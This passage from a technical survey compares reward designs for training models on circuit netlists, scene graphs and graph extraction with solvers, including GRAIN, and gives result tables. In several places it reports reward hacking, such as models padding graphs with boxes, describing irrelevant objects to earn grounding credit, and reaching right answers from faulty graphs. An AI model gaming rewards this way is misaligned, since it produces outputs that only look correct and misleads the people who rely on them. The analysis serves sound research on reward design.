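| Change a connection | 47–97% | 85% | 99% |
| Find everything attached to a node | 15–98% | 53% | 96% |
| Judge whether two netlists are equivalent | 49–90% | 49% | 97% |
| Add a device | 41–83% | 41% | 55% |

Tasks that depend on a single line are nearly solved. Scores vary widely on tasks that require combining information from several lines, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest on almost all of them. Reasoning helped DeepSeek greatly with finding and comparing connections, but much less with adding a device. Rewriting the netlists as Python code helped less than reasoning did. It raised DeepSeek's overall score from 52% to 58% on a smaller sample and left Qwen3.6-Flash's unchanged at 45%.

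Judging equivalence is the closest of these tasks to computing a topology reward. Some models did little better than guessing on this yes-or-no question, while a graph-isomorphism program answers it exactly. This is a good reason to compute such rewards with a program rather than a language model.

Ma and colleagues also show that node names sometimes matter. They allow any consistent renaming when checking whether two netlists are equivalent, but when a model edits a netlist, they count renaming an untouched node as an error, because the user didn't ask for it and other files may rely on the old name. A reward for editing should therefore be stricter about names than a reward for reading drawings.

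### Designing circuits without a reference

A reference circuit is less useful in design, because many circuits can meet the same request, such as one for a voltage converter with four given components and a certain efficiency.

Vijayaraghavan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCircuit-RL*, therefore used a reward with no reference circuit. They first fine-tuned language models on power converters, then trained them further with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. The reward for a circuit is

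$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if its validity score is below } 0.6\\ 1 & \text{if its efficiency or output voltage meets the request}\\ \text{estimated efficiency} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is a validity gate, and the others reward what the circuit does, so two very different topologies can both get a reward of 1. The scores come from trained neural networks rather than a simulator, so the reward is not strictly verifiable.

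The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. A simulator measured validity for circuits with four components. The success rate, which covers circuits with four or five components, is the share of valid circuits that met the request.

| Training | Valid circuits | Success rate | Samples per distinct circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.8% | 69.8% | 2.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 78.4% | 1.46 |
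| With an extra round on efficient circuits | 74.5% | 80.7% | 1.29 |

The model also repeated itself less, which is useful for exploring new designs. The validity network rated 75.1% of the final model's four-component circuits as valid, close to the simulator's 74.5%, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit that network's errors. Most of the remaining invalid circuits had small mistakes in node assignments, the same kind of error that makes a netlist read from a drawing wrong.

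A reward based on performance creates another difficulty, because some kinds of circuit can earn more than others. In *ARCS*, Pathak (2026) trained a small network to choose component values for 32 known topologies. The reward comes from a simulator and has a maximum of 8. Power converters can earn about 8, but amplifiers can earn only about 4.

Suppose four amplifiers score 3, 3, 3 and 4, and four converters score 6, 6, 6 and 7. The overall average is 4.75. If training compares every circuit with that average, it discourages even the best amplifier and reinforces even the worst converter. Pathak normalises the advantages within each topology, as GRPO normally does within each prompt. The best amplifier and the best converter then both get an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. This stops differences between topologies from distorting the choice of values, but it doesn't reward the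 topology itself, which is part of the input.

With this method, 53.1% of the circuits gave physically plausible results in simulation, compared with 43.5% for REINFORCE, an older method that used one running average for all topologies. But the results table suggests that the two methods also used different networks. Before reinforcement learning, the GRPO run's network scored 45.4%, while the one that REINFORCE seems to have used scored 40.1%. The gains from those starting points are 7.7 and 3.4 points, so normalising within topologies probably explains less than half of the 9.6-point difference. With further training, the GRPO run's score fell to 48.8% after 3,500 steps.

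## Objects and relations in images: scene graphs

Unlike a circuit drawing, which normally has one correct set of connections, a photograph has no agreed list of relations. Two people describing the same street scene will write different lists, and both can be right. Rewards for scene graphs therefore compare the model's output with a reference that leaves out many true relations. Much of the design work since 2025 has addressed how to treat relations missing from the reference.

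### An incomplete reference

A scene graph gives each object a label and a bounding box, and writes each relation as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A picture of a rider might produce this output:

```json
{
  "objects": [
    {"id": "person.1", "bbox": [210, 80, 330, 300]},
    {"id": "horse.2", "bbox": [150, 190, 460, 480]},
    {"id": "hat.3", "bbox": [240, 60, 300, 105]}
  ],
  "relationships": [
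    {"subject": "person.1", "predicate": "riding", "object": "horse.2"},
    {"subject": "person.1", "predicate": "wearing", "object": "hat.3"}
  ]
}
```

The four numbers are the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. Many other triplets are true of this picture. For example, the person is on the horse, the horse is under the person, and the hat is above the horse. Annotators usually write down only a few of the true triplets.

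The standard dataset, VG150, has 150 object labels and 50 relation labels. Chen and colleagues found that the human annotators of one image relied heavily on "has" and listed fewer relations than their trained model did. VG150 has no labels for left or right, and *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) added 34 relation labels to fill such gaps. *SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) reports that another dataset, PSG, has 866 training images with no relations.

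The labels are also ambiguous. One annotator writes "person" where another writes "man", or "on" where another writes "parked on", and a program that compares exact text counts these as different.

A relation that the model predicts but the reference graph lacks may well be true, so researchers usually grade scene graphs by recall, the share of reference triplets that the model finds. They also report mean recall, which averages recall across relation types so that a rare relation counts as much as a common one like "on".

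### Three versions of recall as a reward

To build R1-SGG, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then GRPO. The output earns a format reward of 1 if it has the required sections and its answer contains the words "object" and "relationships". The researchers also tried three versions of a second reward, which scores the graph.

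- **Hard Recall** is the share of reference triplets that the output reproduces exactly. All three labels must match, and both boxes must overlap their reference boxes with an IoU above 0.5.
- **Hard Recall + Relax** replaces the exact label match with a similarity score based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. "Man riding horse" then earns most of the credit for "person riding horse".
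- **Soft Recall** gives partial credit for boxes as well. It first pairs predicted objects with reference objects by bipartite matching.

The matching cost is the one given in the section on scoring. Its three weights also appear in the reward for a predicted object $i$ paired with reference object $j$:

$$r(v_i)=\lambda_1\,\text{sim}(c_i,\tilde c_j)+\lambda_2\,\text{IoU}(b_i,\tilde b_j)+\lambda_3\,e^{-\lVert b_i-\tilde b_j\rVert_1}$$

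Here $c$ is a label and $b$ a box, as before. An unpaired object earns nothing. A predicted relation $p_{ij}$ earns credit if its subject and object are paired with reference objects $k$ and $l$:

$$r(e_{ij})=\text{sim}(v_i,\tilde v_k)\cdot\text{sim}(p_{ij},\tilde p_{kl})\cdot\text{sim}(v_j,\tilde v_l)$$

Suppose the reference has "person riding horse" and the model outputs "man on horse". If the similarity is 0.8 for the subjects, 0.6 for the relations and 1 for the identical objects, the triplet scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48, whereas Hard Recall would give it 0.

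The program sums the object rewards and divides by the number of objects in the reference. It does the same for relations, so extra objects and relations never lower the reward. Under the formula as printed, "riding" and "on" could both earn credit for the same reference relation.

### Valid output or better relations?

The table shows results on 5,000 VG150 images, with Hard Recall as the reward. The failure rate measures how often the model doesn't produce a usable graph. Some outputs lacked a required section, and others listed the same desk repeatedly under new numbers.

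| Training | 2B failure rate | 2B recall | 7B failure rate | 7B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.96% | 0.07% | 54.46% | 0.69% |
| SFT | 72.42% | 5.47% | 39.54% | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.34% | 11.89% | 0.04% | 18.34% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.10% | 21.09% | 0.08% | 23.75% |

Reinforcement learning after SFT almost quadrupled the small model's recall, but most of that model's outputs had been unusable before. If failed outputs score zero, its recall on usable outputs was about 19.8% after SFT and 21.1% after reinforcement learning, so producing more valid outputs accounts for an estimated 14 of the 16 points gained. For the 7B model, recall on usable outputs rose from about 15.9% to 23.8%, so more valid outputs account for an estimated 6 of the 14 points gained and better relations for the other 8.

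These estimates probably understate the improvement in relations. The SFT models are likely to fail more often on crowded images, so their usable outputs would come from easier ones. Only 28% of the 2B model's outputs were usable after SFT, which would explain why it seems to do better than the 7B model at that stage (19.8% against 15.9%).

The PSG dataset gives a cleaner comparison, because the 7B model already failed on less than 1% of images after SFT. Reinforcement learning still raised its recall from 24.73% to 43.48% and its mean recall from 17.11% to 33.71%. Average precision for object detection rose only from 40.79 to 42.05, so nearly all of the gain in recall comes from better prediction of relations.

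But a model can also raise recall by writing more relations. When Makarov and colleagues tested R1-SGG on PSG, it found 36.4% of the reference relations, but only 10.5% of the relations it wrote were in the reference. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, the SFT model's graphs are valid but sparse, which also suggests reinforcement learning made the lists of relations longer. Chen and colleagues don't report precision, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from longer lists.

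Specialised detectors still find more of the VG150 relations. OvSGTR has a recall of 26.74%, against 23.75% for the best R1-SGG model, and is much better at detecting objects (33.39 against 19.47). But R1-SGG has nearly twice OvSGTR's mean recall (11.43% against 5.83%), because it does better on rare relations.

On this task, output in a valid format can still be of little use. Without any training on VG150, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed to produce valid output for only 2.94% of the images, but its recall was 0.00% and it detected no objects accurately enough to count. Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better on PSG, where Makarov and colleagues measured a relation F1 of 11.7%.

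SFT before reinforcement learning helped on the training dataset but not on a different one. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model on VG150 and tested it on PSG, recall was 3.03% after SFT alone, 9.10% after both stages and 13.83% after reinforcement learning alone.

### Exact matching against partial credit

The three rewards gave similar recall on VG150 but very different mean recall. All the figures are for the 7B model.

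| Reward | Failure rate | Recall | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Recall | 0.08% | 23.75% | 11.43% |
| Hard Recall + Relax | 0.02% | 24.05% | 9.61% |
| Soft Recall | 0.06% | 21.92% | 5.61% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the reward to the test metric matters more than giving frequent partial credit. The comparison with Soft Recall supports this, but Relax scored slightly higher than Hard Recall on plain recall, though the difference could be due to chance.

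Partial credit for similar words could explain the fall in mean recall, because it weakens the incentive to learn the distinctions that mean recall measures. If "on" earns 60% of the credit for "riding", a model can use "on" nearly everywhere and still collect a good reward. Under exact matching, it would earn credit in those cases only by predicting the rarer label.

Hard Recall is also less sparse than exact match on a whole graph. An image with ten reference relations has eleven possible scores, so the outputs in a GRPO group usually get different scores. The result is therefore evidence against giving partial credit for each relation, but not against giving it for a partly correct graph.

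### Penalties for unsupported relations

Makarov and colleagues kept the recall reward and added a cost for everything the reference doesn't support. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, with the reward

$$R=m\,(R_{\text{base}}+R_{\text{balance}}-P)$$

The validity gate $m$ is 1 for a well-formed graph and 0 otherwise. The base part gives 0.5 for format, up to 1.5 each for object labels and boxes, and up to 3 for relation recall. The balance part adds up to 1 for relation precision and up to 2 for relation F1. The penalty is

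$$P=\left(\frac{\text{unmatched objects}}{\text{predicted objects}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{unmatched relations}}{\text{predicted relations}}\right)^2$$

Squaring makes the penalty small for occasional errors. The penalty is 0.01 if a tenth of the relations are unsupported and 0.25 if half are. Each reference relation can match only one prediction, so writing a relation twice adds an unmatched prediction.

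The parts of the reward were tested on PVSG, a video dataset, with the model given its own graph of the previous frame along with each new frame. All versions started from the same SFT model, so the comparison isolates the reward's effect better than most in this field.

| Reward | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 19.4% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Base | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.0% |
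| Base and balance | 22.4% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Base, balance and penalties | 29.5% | 20.2% | 22.7% |

The base reward raised recall by 5 points and slightly lowered precision, as expected from a reward that ignores extra relations. Adding the precision and F1 terms reversed the loss of precision. The penalties then raised precision by another 7 points without reducing recall.

Makarov and colleagues call the penalised items hallucinations, but some of them are true relations that the annotators left out. The test has the same problem because it measures precision against the same kind of reference. The model may have stopped inventing relations, or it may have learned which true relations annotators tend to skip. Makarov and colleagues also graded PSG outputs with a language model that accepts equivalent labels, which raised relation F1 from 25.3% to 28.0%. The language model compares labels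 for relations that the annotators recorded, so it can't give credit for a relation they missed.

The team removed images with no annotated relations before training. These images would be especially harmful under this reward, because the best output for them is an empty list.

On PSG, the finished model has a higher relation F1 than R1-SGG (25.3% against 15.8%) but finds fewer of the reference relations (21.7% against 36.4%). Which model is better for an application depends on whether missing relations or doubtful ones do more harm there.

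The number of relations that a test counts also affects comparisons with detectors. The detector OED, for example, produces a ranked list of relations. On Action Genome, a dataset of people using objects, OED has a recall of 49.0% and an F1 of 13.4% when the test counts 50 relations per frame, while SceneGraphVLM has a recall of 27.8% and an F1 of 30.8%. If the test counts only the top ten, OED's F1 rises to 27.8%, which removes most of SceneGraphVLM's lead in F1.

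### Graphs for a question or a task

A reference is easier to complete if it covers only what a particular question needs. Batra and colleagues generated about 7,600 multiple-choice questions from annotated images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. For each question they kept only the objects and relations that it mentions. Their model, SpatialThinker, writes a small scene graph, reasons about it and then chooses an answer. It learns by GRPO without SFT, and its reward has a fixed order of priority:

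$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}]\,\big(0.1+0.2\,R_{\text{count}}+0.5\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct answer}]\,R_{\text{spatial}}\big)$$

An output with an invalid format receives no reward. The count part of the reward compares the numbers of objects and relations with those in the reference, weighting objects by 0.7 and relations by 0.3. The spatial part measures how well the boxes fit, but counts only if the answer is correct. An output with a perfect graph but a wrong answer therefore receives 0.3, while one with a correct answer receives at least about 0.6 even if its graph is poor.

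This reward doesn't measure whether a relation is correct, so "person under horse" scores the same as "person riding horse" if the number of relations is the same.

The order of priority came from failed attempts. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions as the team added each part.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and answer rewards | 74.9% |
| With the spatial reward | 23.7% |
| With the count reward | 61.7% |
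| With the order of priority and question-specific references | 76.3% |
| With filtered training questions | 87.9% |

Without a limit on the number of objects, the model filled its graphs with boxes, some of which matched by chance, and accuracy fell sharply. The count reward recovered most of the lost accuracy. The last change to the reward and the smaller references were introduced at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. All the additions to the reward and references together improved on the simple version by only 1.4 points, while filtering out unreliable questions added 11.6.

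A broader comparison, over 14 benchmarks, is more favourable to the full reward. The 7B model averaged 70.5% with it and 67.2% with only format and answer rewards. But the model trained with only those two rewards didn't write a scene graph before answering, so writing the graph may explain part of the difference.

Batra and colleagues also checked how the graphs relate to the answers on 692 questions. The average Jaccard index was 0.96 for object labels but only 0.32 for triplets, which is unsurprising because the reward never compares relations. The model answered 95.3% of questions correctly when the triplet score was at least 0.5, and 79.4% otherwise. Good graphs may help the model answer, but easy images would also lead to good graphs and correct answers.

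Ju, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *MomaGraph*, do reward the relations. Their graphs tell a household robot what it needs for a task. For "turn on the television", the reference contains a remote control, a television and an edge between them. The edge has a functional label, "control", and spatial labels such as "in front of". The edge reward is

$$R_{\text{edges}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\ \max_{\hat e\in\hat E} S(\hat e,e)$$

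$E$ contains the reference edges, $\hat E$ the predicted ones, and $S$ measures the similarity of two edges' labels. Each reference edge is matched to the most similar predicted edge, so extra edges again don't directly lower the reward. Extra objects do lower it, because another part of the reward is the Jaccard index of the two sets of objects. The remaining parts check the type of action, the JSON format and the length.

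The team trained a 7B model on about 1,050 graphs using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about planning. It scored 71.6%, compared with 63.9% after SFT and 60.2% for the untrained model with example graphs in its prompt. GPT-5 also scored 71.6% when it wrote a graph first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.9%, though both models are from 2025.

The score depended heavily on the choice of relations. A version with only spatial relations scored 59.9%, no better than the untrained model, and a version with only functional relations scored 64.9%. Changing the weights of the reward's parts moved the score between 68.2% and 71.6%. Ju and colleagues don't test the edge reward separately, so its contribution is unknown. The trained model scored 65.1% when it answered without writing a graph, which suggests that the graph is useful.

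### Rewarding objects because relations are ambiguous

In *Scene Graph Thinking*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward objects instead of relations. They argue that a reward for relations is inherently ambiguous because several can be valid between the same two objects, while any good line of reasoning has to pass through the right objects.

Their model, SaGe, answers questions about detailed images. As it reasons, it names each object it uses and gives a box and an estimated depth. After SFT on 120,000 examples built from automatically generated scene graphs, the team trains it by GRPO with the reward

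$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{ground}}(v_t)+\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{relevant}}(v_t)+r_{\text{answer}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

$T$ is the number of objects the model mentions, and $A$ is the set of objects named in the question and its answer. The grounding score is 1 if the part of the image inside the box matches the model's description, and 0 otherwise. The relevance score has five levels from 0 to 1, with 1 for an object that fully matches the question and 0.5 for the right object without the attributes in the question.

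Other AI models assign both scores, so this isn't a verifiable reward in the sense used earlier. The relevance term, as printed, divides by the size of $A$ rather than by the number of objects mentioned, so it grows whenever the model mentions another relevant object.

The table shows accuracy for the 3B model on V*, which tests the perception of small details, and on the two halves of CV-Bench, which test spatial understanding.

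| Reward | V* | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 85.9% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| With grounding | 85.0% | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| With relevance | 87.1% | 76.9% | 71.5% |
| With both | 89.0% | 77.8% | 72.3% |

On its own, the grounding reward lowered all three scores. Yang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because the model can earn the grounding reward by accurately describing any conspicuous object, even one the question isn't about. Once the relevance reward discouraged this, the grounding reward improved all three scores.

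The experiment doesn't include a version with an edge reward, so it shows that rewarding objects can work but not that it works better than rewarding relations. The test also measures only the answers. A model could choose the right objects, misstate how they relate and still earn the full reward for its objects and its answer.

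## Graphs extracted from text and passed to a solver: GRAIN

GRAIN, published by Yuan and colleagues in August 2026, trains a model to read a story that contains a network, write the network as a graph, call an algorithm to solve a problem on it and report the answer. The reward scores both the graph and the answer. It can check every edge because a program writes each story around a known graph and can include all of its edges, whereas people who annotate photographs leave out many true relations. Yuan and colleagues also trained a version without the graph score, which gives unusually direct evidence of what a model learns when only its final answer is rewarded.

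### From a story to a solver

In one story, someone has to walk a sick sibling from a junction called Xundral View to a hospital at Zaphrel Summit. The text gives the distances between about ten places, mixed with irrelevant remarks about taxis. The model chooses an algorithm, then writes the roads as JSON, where `"Xundral View": {"Trelvon Bay": 1}` stands for a one-kilometre road. It adds the start, the destination and the name of the algorithm. A program runs the algorithm on this graph and inserts the result into the model's text. The model then reports the answer, which is 16 kilometres by way of Trelvon Bay and Copper Clock Square.

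The solver does the calculation, so the model mainly has to extract the graph from the text correctly. Using the solver accounts for most of GRAIN's accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 37.11% of the test questions correctly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without a solver, and 89.10% after SFT with one.

### One graph in eight texts

Yuan and colleagues also built a benchmark, GRIT, to test whether a model reads the connections or depends on familiar names and phrases. A program generates random graphs and inserts them into templates for 31 scenarios, such as parcel delivery and exam timetables. Each graph appears in eight texts, which combine two wordings (plain mathematical and story) with four kinds of node name.

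| Naming scheme | How a text might describe an edge of weight 7 |
|---|---|
| Canonical | Node 0 connects to Node 1 with weight 7 |
| Random numbers | Server 8392 connects to server 104 with a delay of 7 ms |
| Meaningful names | Xundral View is 7 km from Knights Market |
| Mixed | `0x9A_err` links to `unknown_loc`, and another sentence calls `0x9A_err` "Start_Pt" |

These changes affect models that were not trained on the benchmark. On shortest-path questions in plain wording, Qwen3-4B scored 60% with canonical names and 40% with random numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 52% with meaningful names and 13% with random numbers. DeepSeek 3.2 in reasoning mode varied much less, from 92% to 97%. Each score seems to be based on about 60 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

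The training set has 17,280 texts made from 2,160 graphs. The main test has 2,760 questions about graphs with 10 to 40 nodes and uses the same scenarios as the training set. An out-of-distribution test uses 24 scenarios and sets of names that the model has not seen.

### A reward for the graph and the answer

The reward for an output $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}\rho_{\text{err}} & \text{if the output is malformed}\\ r_{\text{ans}}(\tau)+\lambda\, s_{\text{inv}}(\tau) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

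The penalty $\rho_{\text{err}}$ is a fixed number, but Yuan and colleagues don't give its value. The answer part $r_{\text{ans}}$ checks the final answer. The structure part $s_{\text{inv}}$ is the Jaccard index of the predicted and reference edges, including their weights. Both parts count equally because $\lambda$ is 1.

Because the program chose the node names, it can treat `0x9A_err` and "Start_Pt" as the same node without searching for an alignment. Yuan and colleagues chose the Jaccard index over graph edit distance because it is faster, and over comparing whole matrices because a missing or invented node changes the size of the matrix. Edit distance can work as a reward on small graphs. *OrchDAG* (2025), which trains models to plan connected tool calls, uses a weighted version at every turn.

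The five-node example from the earlier sections (A→B, B→C, B→D, C→E and D→E) shows what the structure part adds. Suppose the question asks for a breadth-first traversal from A, which visits each node's neighbours in alphabetical order before moving further out. The table assumes that the answer part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Output | Traversal | Answer part | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
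| Correct graph | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 2.00 |
| D→E missing | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 1.80 |
| D→E reversed | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 1.67 |
| Correct graph, but starting from B | B, C, D, E | 0 | 1.00 |
| A→B missing | A | 0 | 0.80 |

The first three outputs give the correct answer, so a reward for answers alone would score them the same. Under the full reward, a well-formed output with a correct answer never scores below one with a wrong answer, and the structure part ranks the outputs within each group.

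GRAIN trains with a variant of GRPO from *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025). After each tool result, the training program measures how uncertain the model is about its next few tokens. If uncertainty has risen, the program can start extra attempts from that point instead of from the beginning. The variant made little difference, reaching 96.76% accuracy compared with 96.51% for ordinary GRPO in the ablations.

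### Results on familiar and unfamiliar stories

The table shows accuracy on the main test for three versions of Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Task | SFT, no solver | SFT with solver | GRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 22.13% | 99.58% | 99.38% |
| Fewest colours so that no neighbours match | 46.88% | 93.13% | 92.92% |
| Shortest round trip through every node | 3.54% | 96.88% | 97.92% |
| Fewest nodes that touch every edge | 33.89% | 88.33% | 93.30% |
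| Breadth-first traversal | 71.25% | 82.50% | 98.33% |
| Most central nodes | 45.00% | 74.17% | 92.70% |
| Average | 37.11% | 89.10% | 95.76% |

Reinforcement learning added 6.66 points to the average, and 86% of that gain came from traversal and centrality. On the first three tasks, SFT with a solver had left little to improve.

GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from 2025, averaged 47.45% with the same solver and no training. MA-GTS, a system of six cooperating agents based on GPT-4o-mini, averaged 79.31%. Yuan and colleagues didn't test larger commercial models on all six tasks.

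On unfamiliar scenarios, GRAIN's accuracy fell by 7.80 points to 87.96%, while the SFT model's fell by 15.77 points to 73.33%. However, an appendix reports an accuracy of only 81.25% for GRAIN on 960 out-of-distribution questions, whereas the full set has 1,440. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even perfect answers to the other 480 questions would raise GRAIN's overall accuracy to only 87.5%. If its accuracy were 81.25%, the drop would be 14.5 points, almost as large as the SFT model's. The appendix doesn't include the SFT model's score on those 960 questions, so the claim that GRAIN halves the drop is less secure than its lead on the main test.

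GRAIN also outperformed the SFT model on two outside benchmarks, scoring 97.05% against 92.06% on GraphInstruct and 91% against 88% on GraphArena.

### What the model learns from answers alone

The table combines two sets of results from the ablations. The wording column is the difference in accuracy between plain wording and stories. The naming column is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four naming schemes, calculated from the published variances.

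| Training | Correct answers | Edge F1 | Exact graphs | Wording | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.76% | 98.67% | 97.28% | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Without the structure reward | 84.73% | 94.95% | 63.10% | 11.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Without varied names | 79.21% | not reported | not reported | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| SFT with solver | 89.10% | 97.96% | 90.21% | not reported | not reported |

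The full system's 96.76% is a point higher than its figure in the main results, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is too small to affect the comparisons below.

Without the structure reward, the model answered 84.73% of questions correctly but recovered only 63.10% of the graphs exactly. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 21.6% of all answers were right despite a faulty graph, or about a quarter of the right answers. In the hospital story, for example, the model could leave out the one-kilometre road from Knights Market to Skyline Gardens. The shortest route to the hospital would still be 16 kilometres, so the output would earn the full reward if only the answer counted, but its structure score would fall to about 0.92. The missing road matters if someone reuses the graph to find the way to Skyline Gardens.

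Answer-only reinforcement learning also produced fewer exact graphs than SFT (63.10% against 90.21%). The interpretation depends on where reinforcement learning started, which Yuan and colleagues describe in two ways. One passage describes a brief SFT stage on graphs of at most 14 nodes, in which case the model may never have learned to copy large graphs reliably. Another says that reinforcement learning began from the solver-using model after SFT on the full training set, which would mean that rewarding answers alone damaged an ability the model already had.

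Most of this damage doesn't show up in edge F1 because the graphs are dense. Test graphs with 31 to 40 nodes have 285 edges on average, so one missing edge lowers F1 by only about 0.2 points. But single-edge errors can't account for all the faulty graphs. If edge F1 is an average over questions, the faulty graphs in the answer-only version had an average F1 of about 86%. On graphs of that size, this could mean dozens of wrong or missing edges per graph, or a mixture of graphs with small errors and unreadable outputs. The error analysis covers only the full system, so we can't tell whether the answer-only model skipped edges that didn't affect the answer or made mistakes at random.

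GRAIN's algorithm uses the same normalisation as GRPO, which likely explains how such small differences in the structure score could teach a model to copy 285 edges perfectly. If seven of eight attempts earn the full reward of 2 and the eighth lacks one edge, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the graph has 5 edges or 285. Because the score is exact, this penalty is for a real mistake.

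The ablations include no run with the structure reward alone, so they don't show how much the answer reward contributes. They also don't compare the Jaccard index with an exact-match reward, which might have worked just as well since the SFT model already recovered nine graphs in ten.

### Where a correct answer is a stronger check

Other experiments suggest that the harm from answer-only rewards depends on how much of the structure affects the answer. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to find shortest paths and to decide whether two nodes are connected. The prompts stated the graphs directly, and the models solved the problems without a tool. One reward scored only the format and the final answer. The other also rebuilt the graph from the model's reasoning and subtracted 2 points for invented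 edges or weights.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Then GRPO with the answer reward | 59.2% | 80.5% |
| Then GRPO with the reasoning reward | 93.5% | 96.7% |

The answer reward made Llama worse, mainly on shortest paths, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 24.2%. The reasoning reward helped both models and needs no annotation, because the correct edges are in the prompt. But on eight tests of other kinds of task, such as multi-step questions and planning, Zhang and colleagues found that neither reward was consistently better.

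Optimisation problems are a more favourable case for answer-only rewards. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to turn word problems into programs for a solver. As in GRAIN, the model writes a structure and a solver does the calculation, but the reward depends only on the output format and whether the solver's result matches the known answer. The model averaged 60.48% across five benchmarks, slightly above the 59.38% of a model trained by SFT on worked solutions.

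An example from GRAIN shows why the answer can be a good check. A golf course has to carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart holds four guests, a pull cart holds one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The correct answer is 29 carts. A program that leaves out the 60% limit would give 20, and one that leaves out the guest requirement would give 0. Every important part of this problem affects the answer, whereas most roads in a dense network don't affect a given shortest path.

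Even so, the answer reward improved some parts of the programs much more than others. Two graduate students checked 516 problems and found that the share of fully correct solutions rose from 51.55% to 63.37%. Errors in variables fell from 6.59% to 0.78%, but errors in constraints fell only from 18.02% to 16.09%. Constraints link variables, so they are the closest equivalent to edges. The SFT model wrote 78.7% of constraints correctly in code, compared with 59.7% for Guan and colleagues' model and 58.3% for the untrained one.

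An expert audit gives a rough idea of how often a wrong optimisation model produces the right answer. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three specialists checked 58 outputs whose answers matched the reference, all from an unmodified language model, and found that three (5%) had the wrong structure. The rate for GRAIN without its structure reward is much higher, at about a quarter, though the tasks and training differ. Because two optimisation models can agree for one set of input numbers and disagree for another, *ORGEval* (2025) converts the models to graphs and tests whether they are isomorphic.

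When a model reasons in free text and no solver uses its intermediate steps, its answer may not depend on that reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with answer rewards. On 19 tasks, the model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. On 17, the reasoning alone, without the question, became less sufficient for another model to reach an answer. A little SFT beforehand, or an extra reward for these two properties, largely corrected this. GRAIN's solver makes the answer depend on the written graph, though not necessarily on every edge.

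### Training on renamed copies

Removing the varied names reduced GRAIN's accuracy to 79.21%, a larger loss than removing the structure reward. It also made accuracy differ widely between naming schemes. With the structure reward removed instead, accuracy differed little between naming schemes but by 11 points between plain wording and stories. The published figure is an absolute difference, so we can't tell from it which of the two had higher accuracy.

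This suggests that invariance to names comes mainly from the renamed copies of graphs, not from the "Structure Invariance Reward". The copies prevent the model from relying on particular names, even when the reward covers only answers. The reward compares one output with one reference, so it does not measure whether two renamed copies of a graph led to the same output.

This kind of training may prevent the sensitivity to renaming found in models trained without it. *G1* (2025) trained models on graph problems with rewards for the final answer only, using the Jaccard index when the answer was a set of nodes. In *Lost in Serialization* (2025), Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues tested these models on ten randomly renamed versions of each test graph. The models' numerical answers varied less than those of the original Qwen models, but mostly because they were more often correct. Renaming also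 reduced their accuracy more than it reduced the original models'.

Herbst and colleagues traced one of the losses to how the benchmark numbered its nodes. In a task about matching two groups of nodes, it always numbered one whole group before the other. A model could learn to split the list of numbers instead of following the edges, and random renaming removes that shortcut. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) reports a later test in which the 7-billion-parameter G1 model lost 15 points when the nodes were renumbered and the edges shuffled.

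### Remaining errors and limits

The full GRAIN system failed to recover the exact graph for 75 of the 2,760 test questions. In 33 cases the program couldn't read the graph, and in 23 the set of nodes was wrong. Only 19 cases, or 0.7% of the test questions, had the right nodes but wrong edges or weights. Nine of these graphs had only extra edges, seven had only missing edges, two had only wrong weights, and one had several kinds of error. Large graphs caused more difficulty than dense ones. The system exactly recovered 99.63% of graphs with 10 to 15 nodes and 93.72% of those with 31 to 40.

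All the test graphs in this analysis are undirected, so it does not test for reversed edges, which were a common error in DiagramNet. The stories are also easier than ordinary documents because their templates state every connection, whereas a report about a real supply network may omit connections or contradict itself. People would also have to annotate a reference graph before this reward could score anything.

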